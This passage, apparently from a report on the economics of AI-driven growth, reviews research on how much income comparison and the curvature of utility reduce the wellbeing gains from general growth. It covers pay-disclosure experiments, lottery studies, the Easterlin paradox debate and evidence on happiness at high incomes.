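The true α is probably higher, because Norwegians could already compare houses, cars and job titles before 2001. If comparison accounted for 30% of the happiness gap before 2001, α afterwards would be (0.30 + 0.29)/1.29 = 0.46. Some of the earlier gap may also have existed because happy people earn more, not because income made them happier. Removing that part would raise α further.

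The main threat to the lower bound is that something else may have widened the gap after 2001. Comparing people by internet access helps to rule this out, though those with good access were probably younger and better educated. If low-paid people took others' high pay as good news about their own prospects, that would narrow the gap and make the bound too low.

The result also suggests that α isn't a fixed feature of human nature. In the example above, it rises from 0.30 to 0.46 just because people can see each other's incomes.

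### Colleagues' pay at the University of California

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of California's public employees in a searchable online database. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) used it to run a randomised experiment, reported in *Inequality at Work*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012. They emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the website, and surveyed all employees three to ten days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. At the one campus where the researchers asked, 87% of the people whom the email prompted to visit the site had looked up colleagues in their own department.

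The researchers built a satisfaction index by averaging people's answers about their pay, their job as a whole, and whether their pay was fair compared with others in the department. They had 6,411 usable responses. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the email scored a tenth of a standard deviation lower on the index. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they were "very likely" to look for a new job, an increase of about a fifth. The email had no significant effect on people above the median. Most of the effect on those below it was among the lowest-paid quarter of each department.

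These figures are averages over everyone who got the email, including people who ignored it. If the email affected only the 28% who visited the site because of it, the effect on them was 3.6 times as large, or about a third of a standard deviation. Card and colleagues treat this larger effect as an upper limit for employees in general, because people who care about relative pay were probably more likely to look.

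The email mentioned research on "pay inequality", which might have upset low-paid staff by itself. To test this, the researchers sent some employees at one campus a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay, and it had no significant effect on low-paid staff. The study's results also go against the idea that people mainly take colleagues' high pay as good news about their own prospects, since that would have made low-paid staff more satisfied. Card and colleagues are cautious about this second conclusion, because someone might expect a better future and still be annoyed now.

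This is strong evidence that comparison with colleagues makes low-paid people less satisfied with their work. But there are several obstacles to getting a value of α from it:

- Nobody measured what people had believed about their colleagues' pay before they looked. If they had underestimated it by 20%, the drop in satisfaction implies a comparison effect at least twice as strong as if they had underestimated it by 40%.
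- The experiment didn't change anyone's own pay, so it can't show how much satisfaction a raise would bring. α is a ratio, and this is its denominator.
- One of the three questions in the index asks directly about pay in relation to others. It is bound to react to news about others' pay, even if the news has little effect on people's lives.

People above the median didn't become more satisfied, which matches the German finding that being further ahead of their group didn't make West Germans more satisfied. If people above the median don't care about the comparison, their α is 0, and an α of 0.6 among everyone below the median would mean an average of only 0.3. But the result depends on the comparison group. When Card and colleagues compared faculty members with all faculty on their campus instead of their department, those above the median became significantly more satisfied after the email.

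A person's rank in the department also predicted the response better than the dollar gap between their pay and the median. This matters for growth because doubling everyone's pay doubles the dollar gaps but leaves ranks unchanged. If people minded the dollar gaps, general growth would make the lowest-paid feel further behind every year.

### Lottery winners and their neighbours

Lotteries change people's real wealth at random, so in principle researchers could use them to estimate both parts of the ratio. The winner's gain in wellbeing shows the private benefit of money, and any loss in wellbeing among the neighbours shows the harm from comparison.

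The Dutch Postcode Lottery is especially suitable for studying how neighbours' gains affect happiness. Each week it picks a postal code and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders there, while their neighbours without tickets get nothing. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) compared winners, their neighbours and people elsewhere, and found no fall in happiness among people whose neighbours had won.

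We can't estimate α from this result, because Kuhn and colleagues found no effect on the winners' happiness either. The ratio of the neighbours' loss to the winners' gain is therefore zero divided by zero. The loss would also have been harder to detect than the gain. Suppose a third of the households in a postal code win, α is 0.5, and people compare themselves only with others in that postal code. Each household without a ticket then loses about a sixth of what a winning household gains (0.5 × 1/3).

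Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, found that Swedish lottery players who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. This gain came largely from greater satisfaction with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

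These results are useful for estimating α. They show that money itself raises life satisfaction, so the link between own income and satisfaction in ordinary regressions isn't only due to contented people earning more, and they cast doubt on the claim that most of the benefit of extra money fades within two years. But the winners became richer than the people around them, so their gain includes whatever value they put on relative position. Without data on the neighbours, we can't tell how much of the gain would remain if everyone had won.

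Researchers can also randomise what two people receive, as in an online experiment in *The relative income effect* (2020). Participants reported their wellbeing before and after learning how many points they and another person had received, and whether the points were worth money. Points worth money made them significantly happier than points that weren't, so money mattered to them as more than a score. But we can't infer much about the effects of a permanent rise in living standards from a small payment in an online task.

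### Copying others' spending

The Dutch study did find one effect on neighbours. People without a ticket who lived next door to winners spent significantly more on cars than other people without a ticket, even though most people who won a BMW sold it.

The lottery winners' neighbours spent more, but were not measurably less happy. Envy could explain the extra spending, but the neighbours may instead have talked to the winners about cars and decided that a newer one was worth having, or bought a car that a winner no longer needed.

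The same ambiguity affects research on household budgets. In *Habits and Envy*, Drechsel-Grau and Schmid (2013) used data on the same American families, surveyed every two years from 1999 to 2009. They divided households into ten groups by total spending and calculated, for each household, the average spending of households in higher groups in the same region. When that average was $1,000 higher, the household spent $348 more on things other than housing. When its own spending two years earlier had been $1,000 higher, it spent only $50 more. Drechsel-Grau and Schmid conclude that envy influences spending much more than habit does.

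The $348 is suspiciously large because it implies that households would copy nearly all of the percentage increase in richer households' spending. The richer households spent about $64,000 a year on average, while the typical household in the sample spent about $24,000 outside housing. A 10% rise in the richer households' spending would go with a rise of about 9% in the typical household's non-housing spending.

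Part of the explanation may lie in how the researchers dealt with households that moved between groups. A household that spends more can move up a group, which automatically gives it richer people to compare itself with. To avoid this, Drechsel-Grau and Schmid based their estimate on households that stayed in the same group from one survey to the next. But when spending rises throughout a region, a household can keep its place only if it spends more too, so its spending and the region's would rise together even if nobody copied anyone. A local boom that makes everyone in a region spend more would have the same effect.

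Even a perfect estimate of copying would not be an estimate of α. Copying depends on whether other people's spending makes an extra dollar of one's own spending more valuable. α depends on whether other people's spending makes one worse off. In form A of the utility function, the value of an extra dollar is

c^(−γ) × C^(α(γ−1)).

With γ = 1, the exponent on C is zero, so others' spending doesn't affect a person's own, whatever her α. With γ = 2 and α = 0.5, a person would spend about 2.4% more in a year when others spent 10% more, and correspondingly less at other times. In form B, others' spending doesn't affect a person's own at any value of α. If form A is correct and we take the 9% response at face value, α would be about 1.9 at γ = 2 and 1.4 at γ = 3. Both values imply that general growth makes people worse off, which is another reason to think the $348 reflects more than comparison.

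People can also copy others without being hurt. A family that sees its neighbours enjoying a new heating system may buy one and be better off. A phone is more useful when friends have one too.

As with jobs and savings, researchers can't infer α from people's spending alone, because people could make the same purchases whether they lose a lot or gain a lot from others' wealth. Researchers can estimate α from spending only if they also assume something about how people compare themselves with others.

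Lewbel, Norris and colleagues make such an assumption explicitly in *Consumption Peer Effects and Utility Needs in India* (2021; published in *Quantitative Economics* in 2022). In their model, people need a certain amount of consumption before any extra adds to their wellbeing, and the amount they feel they need rises when their peers spend more. Using Indian household survey data, they estimate that each extra rupee spent by peers reduces a household's utility by as much as losing 0.25 rupees of its own.

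For a household that spends as much as its peers, this is exactly the α defined earlier, so α is 0.25. It differs for other households. If everyone's spending rises by 10%, the share of the benefit that a household loses is

0.25 × C/c.

A household that spends half as much as its peers would lose 50% of the benefit, and one that spends twice as much would lose 12.5%.

Of the studies based on spending or on sudden changes in information and income, this one comes closest to providing a value for α. But its estimate of 0.25 depends on the assumption that feeling a greater need means being worse off. Someone may buy smarter clothes because her colleagues do and feel no less content. And if the wealth of others hurts her without changing what she buys, the estimate leaves that harm out. India is also much poorer than the countries in most of the other studies, and evidence on how α changes with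 income is mixed.

### From local shocks to general growth

Even a clean estimate of the harm from one person's gain covers only the people surveyed. If eleven friends each compare themselves with the average of the other ten, a $1,000 raise for one of them increases the reference income of each of the others by $100. With an α of 0.5, each of the ten loses the equivalent of $50, for a total of $500, half of the raise. To find that α, a researcher would need to add up the losses of everyone who compares themselves with the person who got the raise. A study of lottery winners' next-door neighbors, or of an email about pay in one department, misses many of those losses.

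Like the studies of neighbours, such research therefore probably underestimates α for general growth. The Norwegian records are an exception because they covered the whole country and people could look up anyone.

The average effect of an event can also be misleading. Across all the employees who got the Californian email, satisfaction fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. But better information lowers some people's view of their own position and may raise others', so the average effect could be zero even if people cared only about position. We need to know how much wellbeing differs between high and low positions, and how much of the total benefit of income that difference accounts for. The widening gap that Perez-Truglia found is partial evidence on this, while the Californian experiment shows only the direction of the effect.

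Card and colleagues also measured satisfaction within days of the email, when the news was fresh. People might get used to it, or they might leave for a job where they compare better. Two to three years later, turnover among the lowest-paid quarter was 2.3 percentage points higher for those who got the email, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. If people can escape an unflattering comparison by changing jobs, the harm from a pay disclosure will shrink over time. They can't escape this way when incomes rise everywhere, because the people in the next job will be richer too.

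## Comparing nations and decades

In principle, the cleanest way to estimate α is to compare how national growth affects wellbeing with how a higher income affects one person's wellbeing. Researchers then don't have to guess whether people compare themselves with neighbours, colleagues or people their own age.

Economists have run versions of this test since 1974 and still disagree about the result, mainly because average survey answers change slowly and depend on many things besides income.

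### Easterlin's case

Richard Easterlin's 1974 article compared average happiness across countries and, for the United States, across years. In a survey of 14 countries from around 1960, ten had average ratings within half a point of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, although some were far richer than others. American happiness had risen and then fallen, with no clear trend overall. Yet within every country, richer people were happier than poorer ones. Moses Abramovitz named this contradiction the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to O'Connor's (2026) memoir of him, *Richard A. Easterlin*.

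Easterlin explained the paradox by arguing that people judge what they have against a norm of what they ought to have. The norm rises with average income, so "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all". Getting used to money can't explain the paradox alone, because then the rich would be no happier than the poor in the same country. Comparison can explain both why the rich are happier and why raising everyone's income doesn't make everyone happier.

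As surveys of more countries became available, Easterlin accepted that richer countries are happier on average. *The Easterlin Paradox*, by Easterlin and O'Connor, states the modern version of the paradox, which is that the long-term growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related. For each country, they calculate the average yearly growth in GDP per person over at least ten years, and preferably longer, and fit a straight line through its happiness scores to get the average yearly change. Using two datasets covering up to 123 countries, they conclude that happiness did not rise faster in countries where GDP per person grew faster.

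In *The Easterlin Paradox*, the latest defence of the paradox, O'Connor (2026) reports that even the largest relationship he and Easterlin estimated implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Beja (2018), in *Testing the easterlin paradox*, similarly argues that a long-run relationship can be statistically significant but practically zero.

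But one point in 100 years is not small compared with the effect of personal income. An extra 1% a year for 100 years makes a country 2.7 times richer than it would have been. By the estimates below, someone who earns 2.7 times as much as a compatriot rates her life only about 0.6 points higher on a ladder from 0 to 10. If national growth brings a full point, α is below zero. O'Connor and Easterlin's other estimates are smaller, so this doesn't settle the matter, but a small effect of growth is evidence for a high α only if it is small relative to the effect of personal income, which is also modest.

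### Gradients within countries, between countries and over time

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, based their case against Easterlin mainly on this comparison. They put answers from different surveys on a common index, where one unit is the typical spread of wellbeing within a country, and estimated the gradient of that index with respect to the logarithm of income. A gradient of 0.3, for example, means that doubling income goes with a rise of about 0.2 units.

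The table gives their gradients and the values of α they imply. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated assuming that the errors in the two gradients are independent. For Europe and Japan, Stevenson and Wolfers give no matching gradient among individuals, so the calculation uses 0.3, which is typical of their other estimates.

| Survey | Gradient among individuals | Gradient for national income | Implied α | Range |
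|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Between countries** | | | | |
| Gallup World Poll, ladder, 2006 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.2 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Pew, ladder, 2002 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| World Values Survey, life satisfaction | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 |
| World Values Survey, happiness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| **Over time** | | | | |
| World Values Survey, life satisfaction | 0.23 | 0.31 | −0.3 | −0.9 to 0.2 |
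| World Values Survey, happiness | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.6 | −1.3 to 0.2 |
| Europe, life satisfaction, 1973–2007 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Japan, life satisfaction, 1958–2007 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| United States, happiness, 1972–2006 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that comparison plays a limited role, and the table supports them except for the United States. They also point out that Easterlin's early data did not rule out a link between national income and wellbeing. The survey from around 1960 gives a gradient of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with an α of either 0 or 1.

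Few people can gain more from a general raise than from one that only they receive, so the most likely explanation for the negative values of α is that the estimated gradient among individuals is too low. A survey records income in a single year, which may be unusually good or bad, while differences between countries last for decades. Stevenson and Wolfers cite estimates that about half of the variation in Americans' yearly incomes is temporary. The gradient among individuals should therefore be about 90% higher if people spread temporary gains over their whole lives, or about 30% higher if many people spend money as it comes.

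With these corrections, the Gallup comparison gives an α between 0.05 and 0.35 instead of −0.2. The range is 0.5 to 0.7 for Europe and 0.4 to 0.6 for Japan. Stevenson and Wolfers are not sure the correction is right, since happiness in America responds more, not less, to the business cycle than to lasting differences in income. Correcting for happy people earning more would lower α again.

Stevenson and Wolfers, joined by Daniel Sacks, returned to the dispute in a 2012 article that used new data. The encyclopedia entry *Easterlin paradox* notes that the article in places treats the paradox as a conflict between comparisons of people and comparisons of countries. Easterlin's side no longer disputes that richer countries are happier, so the estimates over time matter most.

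### Length of the series and the transition countries

Happiness falls in recessions and recovers as the economy does. A series that starts in a slump and ends in a boom will therefore show income and happiness rising together, even if they are unrelated in the long run. In *Paradox Lost?* (2017), Easterlin argued that his critics had mixed such short-term growth rates with long-term ones, making a flat relationship look positive.

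Stevenson and Wolfers' results partly support him. The American business cycle affects happiness about five times as much as their gradients between countries would predict. In the World Values Survey, their gradient for life satisfaction is 0.60 when they compare each country's consecutive surveys, but 0.31 when they compare its first survey with its last. In Europe it falls from 0.58 with five-year averages to 0.33 with ten-year averages. The smaller gradients over longer spans are still as large as the gradient among individuals.

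Even over long spans, the expected effect is small. If α is 0 and one country grows a percentage point faster than another for 20 years, its average rating should rise by about 0.13 points more on a ten-point scale. The World Values Survey interviews roughly 1,400 people per country each time, so sampling error alone gives the difference between two countries' changes a standard error of about 0.11 points. Using dozens of countries averages out much of that error, but it doesn't as easily average out errors from other sources, such as new question wordings or a rise in unemployment just before the interviews. To tell an α of 0 from one of 0.5, researchers would need to detect a difference of about 0.06 points. A finding of "no significant relationship" is therefore weak evidence for an α of 1.

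Much of the remaining disagreement is about formerly communist countries. Their incomes collapsed around 1990, and in most of them the surveys began only afterwards, so the data cover the recovery but not the fall. O'Connor and Easterlin grouped 13 such countries separately and found that, among them, happiness did not recover faster where the economy grew faster.

In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, the critics reply that the link between growth and life satisfaction survives without the transition economies. They accept that someone could call the data too noisy to be entirely convincing, but deny that the data robustly show that long-run growth fails to raise life satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers also call their estimates over time imprecise and fragile, and say that a few unusual countries strongly influence them, including Korea, Ireland and those of the former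 Eastern bloc.

Leaving out the transition countries is reasonable when estimating α. The end of communism brought unemployment, weaker safety nets and political upheaval as well as lower incomes, so those countries' experience is weak evidence about the effects of steady growth. But leaving them out also removes some of the largest changes in income, which makes the margin of error on α even wider.

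### Changes in the questions and the samples

Japan was once the best example of the paradox. Income per person rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, but average life satisfaction appeared unchanged. Stevenson and Wolfers had the original survey questions translated and found that they had changed three times. Before 1964, the top answer was roughly that the respondent was generally but not endlessly satisfied. In 1964 it became "completely satisfied", and the share choosing it fell from 18.3% to 4.4% in a year. In 1970 the question changed from life at home to life in general, and in 1992 the wording changed again.

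Within each of the first three periods, satisfaction rose with income, with gradients of 0.16 to 0.19. After 1992 the economy barely grew and satisfaction fell. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that unemployment caused most of the fall. The 0.24 in the table adjusts for unemployment. Without that adjustment, the gradient is 0.16 and α is about 0.5 instead of 0.2. Either way, the Japanese data no longer support an α of 1.

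The World Values Survey has a similar problem. In its third and fourth rounds, the life satisfaction question came right after one about the household's finances, which people tend to rate about a point lower than their lives. Answers to the two questions became more closely correlated, which suggests that thinking about money influenced how people rated their lives. If the new order lowered answers equally in every country, researchers can remove its effect by adjusting for the survey round. The adjustment raises Stevenson and Wolfers' gradient over time for life satisfaction from 0.31 to 0.58, but lowers the happiness gradient from 0.39 to 0.26. O'Connor agrees that researchers must correct for such changes or drop the affected surveys.

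Changes in who is surveyed can also distort comparisons over time. O'Connor offers Nigeria as a counterexample to the idea that growth helps poor countries most, because its GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. India's satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth. But Stevenson and Wolfers note that the surveys of both countries around 1990 mostly covered educated people in cities, who were probably happier than average. If later surveys reached the rest of the population, the measured average would drop even if nobody felt worse. Stevenson and Wolfers leave out those early surveys for this reason.

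The European Union admitted poorer countries with less satisfied populations, which held down its average life satisfaction even as satisfaction rose in most member states. With a fixed set of countries, life satisfaction rose by about 0.006 units a year while the logarithm of GDP per person rose by 0.020. This gives a gradient of 0.3, which would put α at about 0. The table's lower gradient of 0.19 comes from comparing each country with itself over time and counts every country equally.

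### The flat American series

The United States is Easterlin's strongest remaining case. GDP per person rose by 93% between 1972 and 2006, and happiness fell slightly. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that this contradicts their other results, but argue that the growth in GDP overstates what most households gained. Average family income in the happiness survey rose by only about 38%, and much of that went to the rich. Because an extra dollar adds less to the happiness of richer people, the rise in income should have increased average happiness only as much as a 19% raise for everyone.

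This makes the series less of a puzzle and changes the α it implies. If people compare themselves with average income, the expected change in happiness is

0.22 × (0.17 − 0.32α),

where 0.17 and 0.32 are the logarithms of the 19% and 38% rises. With α at 0.5, the expression is almost zero, so unequal growth and a moderate concern for relative income would together produce a flat line. The measured decline gives an α of about 1.0, with a range from 0.25 to 1.8. The American data are therefore still evidence for comparison, but they no longer rule out values well below 1.

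More recent data suggest that something other than income is also lowering American happiness. *Economic growth and social crisis* (Akao and Bartolini, 2026) follows the same survey to 2024. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, the share of happy people began to fall in every fifth of the income distribution, though later and less steeply among the rich. The richest fifth gained the most income and moved further ahead of everyone else, so neither absolute nor relative income can explain why it became less happy. Akao and Bartolini blame the decline of social capital, meaning trust, friendship and community life. If they are right, the loss of social capital hides some of the benefit of growth, and the American data make α look higher than it is.

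But in Akao and Bartolini's model, growth weakens social ties, and people then work and spend more to make up for the loss, which produces more growth. This loss should count towards α, because it takes away part of the benefit of extra income when everyone gets richer. Jones's models leave it out. The evidence that growth causes the loss is mostly that the two have occurred together. O'Connor cites a finding by Mikucka and colleagues that growth is more likely to go with rising happiness where inequality is stable or falling and social capital holds up. So growth doesn't have to bring this loss, and nobody knows whether AI-driven growth would.

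### What else differs between rich and poor countries

The gradients between countries are the most precise in the table but the hardest to interpret. Rich countries also tend to have better health, more democracy and less corruption, and Stevenson and Wolfers did not try to separate these from income. Under Easterlin's head-start hypothesis, as O'Connor describes it, the countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first already had strong institutions and better education, and were also the first to adopt unemployment protection, workers' rights and safety nets. These policies could then make people in rich countries happier even if income had no effect on happiness.

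If so, the gradient between countries is too steep and the α it implies is too low. But the hypothesis can't explain away the estimates over time, because comparing each country with itself removes lasting differences between countries. It also doesn't justify controlling for everything that comes with wealth. If growth pays for hospitals and pensions, their benefits should count towards the value of growth, as the benefits of safer streets did in the studies of neighbours.

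### Comparison across borders

The test also assumes that people compare themselves only with others in their own country. If a Portuguese worker compares her life with life in Germany, growth in Portugal raises her wellbeing partly by raising her relative position. Her wellbeing would rise less if all countries grew at once.

Grimes and Reinhardt (2015), in *Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing*, used surveys of 27 mostly European countries between 1998 and 2009 to relate life satisfaction to a person's own income, the average income of compatriots of the same sex, age group and employment status, and national income relative to the western European average. In the richer countries, the coefficient was 0.349 on own income and −0.354 on compatriots' income, so α within the country is about 1. In the mostly eastern European transition countries, α is about 0.65. The coefficient on relative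 national income was 4.16 in the richer countries and about 2.0 in the others. They conclude that a country gains wellbeing by growing faster than others and loses it by falling behind.

That effect is hard to believe, because it implies that a 10% rise in national income does as much for a person as more than tripling her own income. Some of the surveys took place during the financial crisis, so the coefficient may reflect how strongly people react to recessions. It also can't separate the effect of relative national income from that of absolute national income. Grimes and Reinhardt adjust for the survey round, and within a round the western European average is nearly constant, so a country's relative income rises almost exactly when its absolute income does. Grimes and Reinhardt would have found much the same result if national growth made people happier for reasons unrelated to other countries.

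Becchetti and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that people in developed European countries were less satisfied when other countries' incomes rose. The effect was stronger for nearby countries and for people who followed the media more.

Even a moderate effect of this kind would matter for α. If the gradient is 0.3 among individuals and 0.24 for national growth, as in Japan, α is 0.2. But if a third of the gain from national growth comes from catching up with or overtaking other countries, worldwide growth would have a gradient of only 0.16, and α would be 0.47. If people cared only about their income relative to the rest of the world, the test would give an α of 0 for national growth, although the right value for worldwide growth would be 1.

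Such an effect would be easy to miss. As the world got richer, it would lower answers everywhere from one survey round to the next. The new question order also lowered answers this way, and adjusting for the round would remove both effects, so the World Values Survey table doesn't make that adjustment in its estimates over time. The relevant α depends on how AI-driven growth spreads. If it mainly benefits the countries that develop AI, their citizens may gain standing in the world at the expense of everyone else.

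### Rescaling over time

If people rate their lives more strictly as life improves (rescaling), reported wellbeing understates the gains from national growth and estimates of α are too high. If richer people also rate their lives more strictly than their poorer compatriots do, the reported gap between them is too small as well, which reduces the bias in α.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, measure rescaling by comparing how satisfied people said they were with how satisfied they later remember being. Suppose Americans rated their lives 6.5 on average in one year, and five years later said they had been at 5.5 back then. If they remember correctly, the old 6.5 equals 5.5 on the scale they use now, so an unchanged average of 6.5 would mean their lives had improved by one point. By linking such comparisons and allowing for errors in memory, Prati and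 Senik rebuilt American life satisfaction from 1959 to 2008. The corrected series rises with GDP per person, though how closely depends on how they assume people rescale, and the Easterlin paradox disappears.

Taken literally, this would bring α for the United States down to a low value. But the method relies on memory, and Prati had found earlier that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much it has improved. Easterlin's explanation was that people trying to remember how satisfied they were instead judge how well off they were. Someone who recalls a cold flat and no car may give the past a 5 even if she felt like a 7 at the time. Prati and Senik acknowledge that rescaling and a real rise in people's standards would produce the same data, and that no study has been able to separate them. They don't estimate how much of the flat trend each one explains.

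They offer some evidence that rescaling is real. Most people they asked said that what they mean by 0 and 10 had changed somewhat. Ukrainians' reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, while the corrected measure fell sharply. Reported satisfaction also stayed flat in many countries during the lockdowns of 2020, while the corrected measure fell. It seems unlikely that a war would leave Ukrainians as satisfied as before, so the reported scores probably miss large changes. The corrected scores may exaggerate the changes, since people in a war will remember peace fondly however they felt at the time.

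Questions about specific experiences leave less room for rescaling. The Gallup World Poll asked people in about 130 countries whether, the day before, they had smiled or laughed a lot, been in physical pain, or felt various emotions for much of the day. Comparing Stevenson and Wolfers' estimates within and between countries implies an α of 0.1 for physical pain, 0.2 for enjoyment, 0.3 for smiling and laughing, 0.5 for depression and 0.8 for sadness. For worry it is about 1, since richer people worried less than others in their own country, but people in richer countries worried no less than people in poorer ones. As in the American studies of neighbours, comparison with others seems to matter more for some feelings than for others. The data compare countries at one time, so better health care and safer lives in richer countries may explain part of the gap in pain and enjoyment.

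## Whether wellbeing keeps rising at high incomes

The risk cutoff depends on γ, the curvature of utility, at least as much as on α. In Jones's single-gamble model, raising γ from just above 1 to 2 lowers the cutoff from 35% to about 5%. Surveys that include high earners provide some evidence on γ. If extra money stopped making people happier above some income, rich countries might already be close to the ceiling on utility, and AI-driven growth would benefit them little except through longer lives.

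### The plateau at $75,000

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) is the best-known evidence for such a ceiling. It uses more than 450,000 answers from a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. People said whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day, and rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10.

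Feelings improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. People earning over $120,000 felt no better than those earning $90,000 to $120,000, but they rated their lives 0.23 points higher on the ladder. That gap was the same as the one between the $90,000–120,000 group and the group below it. So even this study found no plateau in how people judged their lives.

### Feelings reported by smartphone

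Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They answered about 1.7 million times in total, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Their median household income was $85,000.

Average feelings and life satisfaction both rose in a straight line against the logarithm of income. For feelings, the slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. The gap in average feelings between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was therefore about the same as the gap between households on $60,000 and $180,000.

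Killingsworth argues that earlier studies found a plateau because their yes/no questions left no room for improvement. In those studies, over 70% of the poorest respondents' answers were already the best possible, as were well over 80% of high earners' answers. On his scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

Killingsworth's participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 36% were men. He argues that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line. Participants' incomes also closely matched the census. This is fairly convincing for ordinary incomes but less so at the top, because only 1.2% of participants, about 400 people, reported more than $500,000. Killingsworth treated them all as earning $625,000.

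Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, compared people at the same position in the happiness distribution of each income group. These are some of their slopes:

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
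|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Wellbeing plateaus at high incomes only among the least happy 15–20% of people, who may have troubles that money can't fix, such as bereavement or depression. In the middle of the happiness distribution, the line relating wellbeing to income is about straight, and at the 85th percentile it gets steeper above $100,000. The average line is straight partly because the flattening at the bottom and the steepening at the top offset each other.

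Income has a small overall effect on feelings. Median happiness is only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

### Rich and poor countries

Some economists have claimed that higher income stops raising a country's wellbeing once basic needs are met. Richard Layard put the threshold at $15,000 per person and later at $20,000. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested this claim with Gallup World Poll data from 155 countries. The gradient of ladder ratings against log GDP per person was 0.25 in countries below $15,000 and 0.67 in countries above it. Smaller surveys gave noisier results but rarely showed a significantly weaker link among rich countries.

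They also compared people within 98 countries. The gradient was steeper for households above $15,000 than for those below in 61 countries, and shallower in 37. In an American poll from 2007, 72% of people with household incomes of $100,000 to $150,000 were very satisfied with their lives, as were 93% of those on $250,000 to $500,000 and everyone above $500,000. But those last two groups had only 15 and 8 people.

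Not all studies find that wellbeing keeps rising at high incomes. Killingsworth cites a 2018 analysis of the World Poll by Jebb and colleagues, who found that feelings plateaued at around $75,000 and life evaluation at a higher income.

### Millionaires and billionaires

In 2024 Killingsworth compared his American participants with much richer people from two older surveys. According to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people earning $15,000 to $30,000, about 4.6 for those earning around $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for people with millions or billions. The gap in life satisfaction between the richest and middle-income groups was almost three times the gap between the middle- and low-income groups.

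The figures for the very wealthy should be read with caution. If satisfaction kept rising with log income at the rate between the two lower groups, it would reach 5.8 at an income of roughly $3 million a year, but most of the millionaires earned far less. Their answers came from *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 2,129 people in 17 countries with at least $1.5 million each. Their median personal income was between $100,000 and $150,000, and about a third earned less than $50,000.

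Wealth may matter in its own right, since it brings security that a salary doesn't. But the surveys also differed. The millionaires were older and mostly men, and three quarters of them lived outside the United States. They rated their agreement with the statement "All things considered, I am satisfied with my life", whereas Killingsworth's participants rated how satisfied they were from "Not at all" to "Extremely". People probably find it easier to agree strongly that they are satisfied than to call themselves extremely satisfied.

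Comparisons among millionaires avoid this problem and show a much smaller rise in satisfaction. Average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across wealth groups from $1.5 million to over $15 million. Millionaires with incomes above $1 million were slightly less satisfied than those with incomes below $50,000. This looks like a plateau, although scores near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to rise.

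The comparison's data on billionaires come from 49 people on the 1983 Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. Donnelly and colleagues describe them as somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas. Killingsworth told CBS News, in *Yes, money can buy happiness*, that it is "hard to say" whether happiness eventually plateaus, and he called the roles of wealth and income an open question.

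### What a straight line says about γ

In Jones's utility function, the slope of utility against the logarithm of consumption is

c^(1−γ).

With γ = 1 the slope is always 1, so the line is straight. With γ = 2 the slope halves each time consumption doubles, so the line flattens towards an upper limit.

Killingsworth's two slopes therefore give a rough test of γ. He split his sample near the median income, so the typical household earned about $45,000 in the lower group and about $137,500 in the upper group, three times as much. Given the lower slope of 0.109, the upper slope should be about 0.036 if γ = 2 and 0.062 if γ = 1.5. It was 0.110, so reported wellbeing behaves like logarithmic utility (γ = 1), with no ceiling in the range where he has plenty of data.

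Killingsworth draws the same conclusion about the value of a dollar. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, he estimates that the same money brings 100 times as much happiness to people earning $40,000 as to people earning $4 million. That is the ratio for γ = 1, whereas γ = 2 would make it 10,000.

A γ well above 1 fits better for the least happy people, whose slope falls by more than 80% above $100,000. Jones's models add up everyone's utility, so the relevant line is the average one, which implies a γ of about 1, lower than the values of 2 and 3 that he also uses.

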